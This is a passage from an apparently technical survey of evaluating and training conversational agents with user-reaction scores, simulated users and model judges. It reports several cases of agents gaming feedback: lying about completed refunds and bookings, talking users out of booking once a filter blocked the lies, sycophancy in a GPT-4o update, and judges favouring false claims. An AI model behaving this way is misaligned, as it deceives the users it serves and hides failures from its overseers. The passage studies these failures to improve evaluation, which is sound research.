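Some errors in these messages are systematic. FACA's reaction scores, for example, are higher when the user confirms or closes the conversation than when the user objects. A customer who hears that a refund has gone through will probably say thank you, whether or not the agent issued it. Customers may also object when the agent correctly refuses a request that breaks the company's rules. An agent trained on reaction scores alone would learn to make false promises and give in to pressure. FACA adds these scores to the verdict on the whole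 task, which limits the problem when that verdict is correct.

A better definition of success can help with refusals. *EIBench* includes scenes in which a simulated user pressures the agent to cross a boundary. Each scene has its own target, and here the agent can meet it without fully satisfying the user. The agent has to keep the boundary while making the user less frustrated and more willing to continue. Current models comforted people and built rapport well but had difficulty with these scenes.

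### Simulated users

A simulated user can make a bad policy look good by being more helpful than a real one. Suppose it knows that it wants the figure for 2018 and corrects the agent whenever the agent guesses 2019. If the agent then succeeds nine times in ten, guessing succeeds with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

This is more than the 0.9 for asking the clarifying question. A real user who sees only "909 dollars" may have no reason to object. ACT avoids this error because its simulated conversations end at the agent's first answer. A simulated user with endless patience causes the opposite mistake, because the agent is not penalized for needless questions.

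*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with real users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. General language models instructed to play a user were too compliant, so the chatbot appeared to make fewer mistakes than it did with real people. The researchers first trained a simulator by SFT on real conversations. They then trained a second model to tell real conversations from simulated ones, used it to find the simulator's least convincing messages, and sampled alternatives. Finally, they used DPO to train the simulator to prefer the more convincing messages, so the contrastive pairs trained the simulated user instead of the agent.

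To test the simulators, Zhu and colleagues measured how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes in real and simulated conversations. The correlation between the two rates was 0.48 when GPT-4o played the user and 0.53 with the simulator trained only by SFT. It rose to 0.82 after two rounds of DIAL and was 0.78 after the third. These values are uncertain because they are based on only 14 versions. GPT-5 identified the mistakes in both the real and the simulated conversations.

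Making the simulated user more realistic also lowered the agent's apparent success rate. In a test on booking dialogues, the same agent succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with the SFT simulator and 93.0 percent with the simulator after three rounds of DIAL. The scoring relied on the simulated user to decide when the conversation was complete and did not check the agent's answers. The drop may therefore mean that the new simulator was harder to satisfy, but the test had no real users to confirm that 93.0 percent was closer to the agent's true success rate.

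Simulated users can be too reluctant as well as too compliant. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used customer-service conversations in which the merchant tried to obtain the customer's contact details. Real customers gave them in 51.2 percent of conversations, compared with 5.8 percent when Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the customer and 79.7 percent when Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro did. The same agent could therefore seem very poor or very good depending on which model simulates the customer.

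TRACER trains a simulator by SFT on real conversations and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for matching how a real customer's interest changes and where it ends. The table shows why sounding human is not enough. For the last column, annotators saw one real and one simulated conversation and had to pick the real one, so 50 percent means they could not tell them apart.

| Simulated customer | Gave contact details | Same outcome as the real customer | Annotators picked the real one |
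|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.2% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 79.2% | 49.5% |

After SFT, the simulator already sounded fairly human but agreed to share its details far less often than real customers did. The final version agreed at almost exactly the same average rate as real customers, but its outcome still differed from the real customer's in about one conversation in five.

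Chen and colleagues also used the simulator to compare seven assistants. The simulator's ranking by success at obtaining contact details agreed closely with a ranking from people who played customers (correlation 0.96). It agreed less well with a ranking by reply quality (0.57, which could be chance with only seven assistants). A realistic simulator can reproduce the measured outcome well, but the developer still has to choose the right outcome to measure. Obtaining contact details serves the merchant, and an agent could do it through pressure as well as through good advice.

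### What the safeguards correct

Using several judges helps when their errors are independent. If two judges each accept one bad label in ten, both will accept only one in a hundred, but the rate stays at one in ten if the same feature misleads them both. Ding's results favour judges from different model families, though the differences were small. All five of Advani's judges preferred false claims to honest failures, so a vote among them would have repeated the error. Combining the best judge with the word-frequency classifier raised the score only from 0.834 to 0.855.

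Discarding doubtful pairs also removes good data. In Ding's samples, more than a third of the rejected labels were valid. A filter can also push the agent toward mistakes that the judge does not detect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, the filter stopped the agent from lying about successful bookings, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding safety data, even up to 75 percent of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It also improved the agent's scores on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

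Some errors become visible only later. In Zhao and colleagues' study of command-line agents, half of the failed runs contained the decisive mistake by step 7, but it took until about step 16 for half to show an outward sign of it. A customer may praise the agent today for filing a ticket and discover next week that no ticket exists. Waiting to judge the conversation until the ticket can be checked would catch the lie. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update to too much focus on short-term feedback. It announced a plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight but included no results to show whether this works.

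Delaying the verdict on a conversation slows training and makes credit assignment harder. It also may not correct manipulation that changes what the user wants. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether the longer horizons made the harm worse. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training methods improve.

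Trials with real users avoid a simulator's errors, but users can still approve of wrong answers. CollabLLM's online study measured satisfaction and time spent, and both can improve when a user accepts a wrong answer quickly. OpenAI's trial with real people favoured the sycophantic model. A trial of a booking agent should therefore also record whether the ticket exists, and it should report results separately for the users who are easiest to mislead, since an average can hide harm to 2 percent of users.
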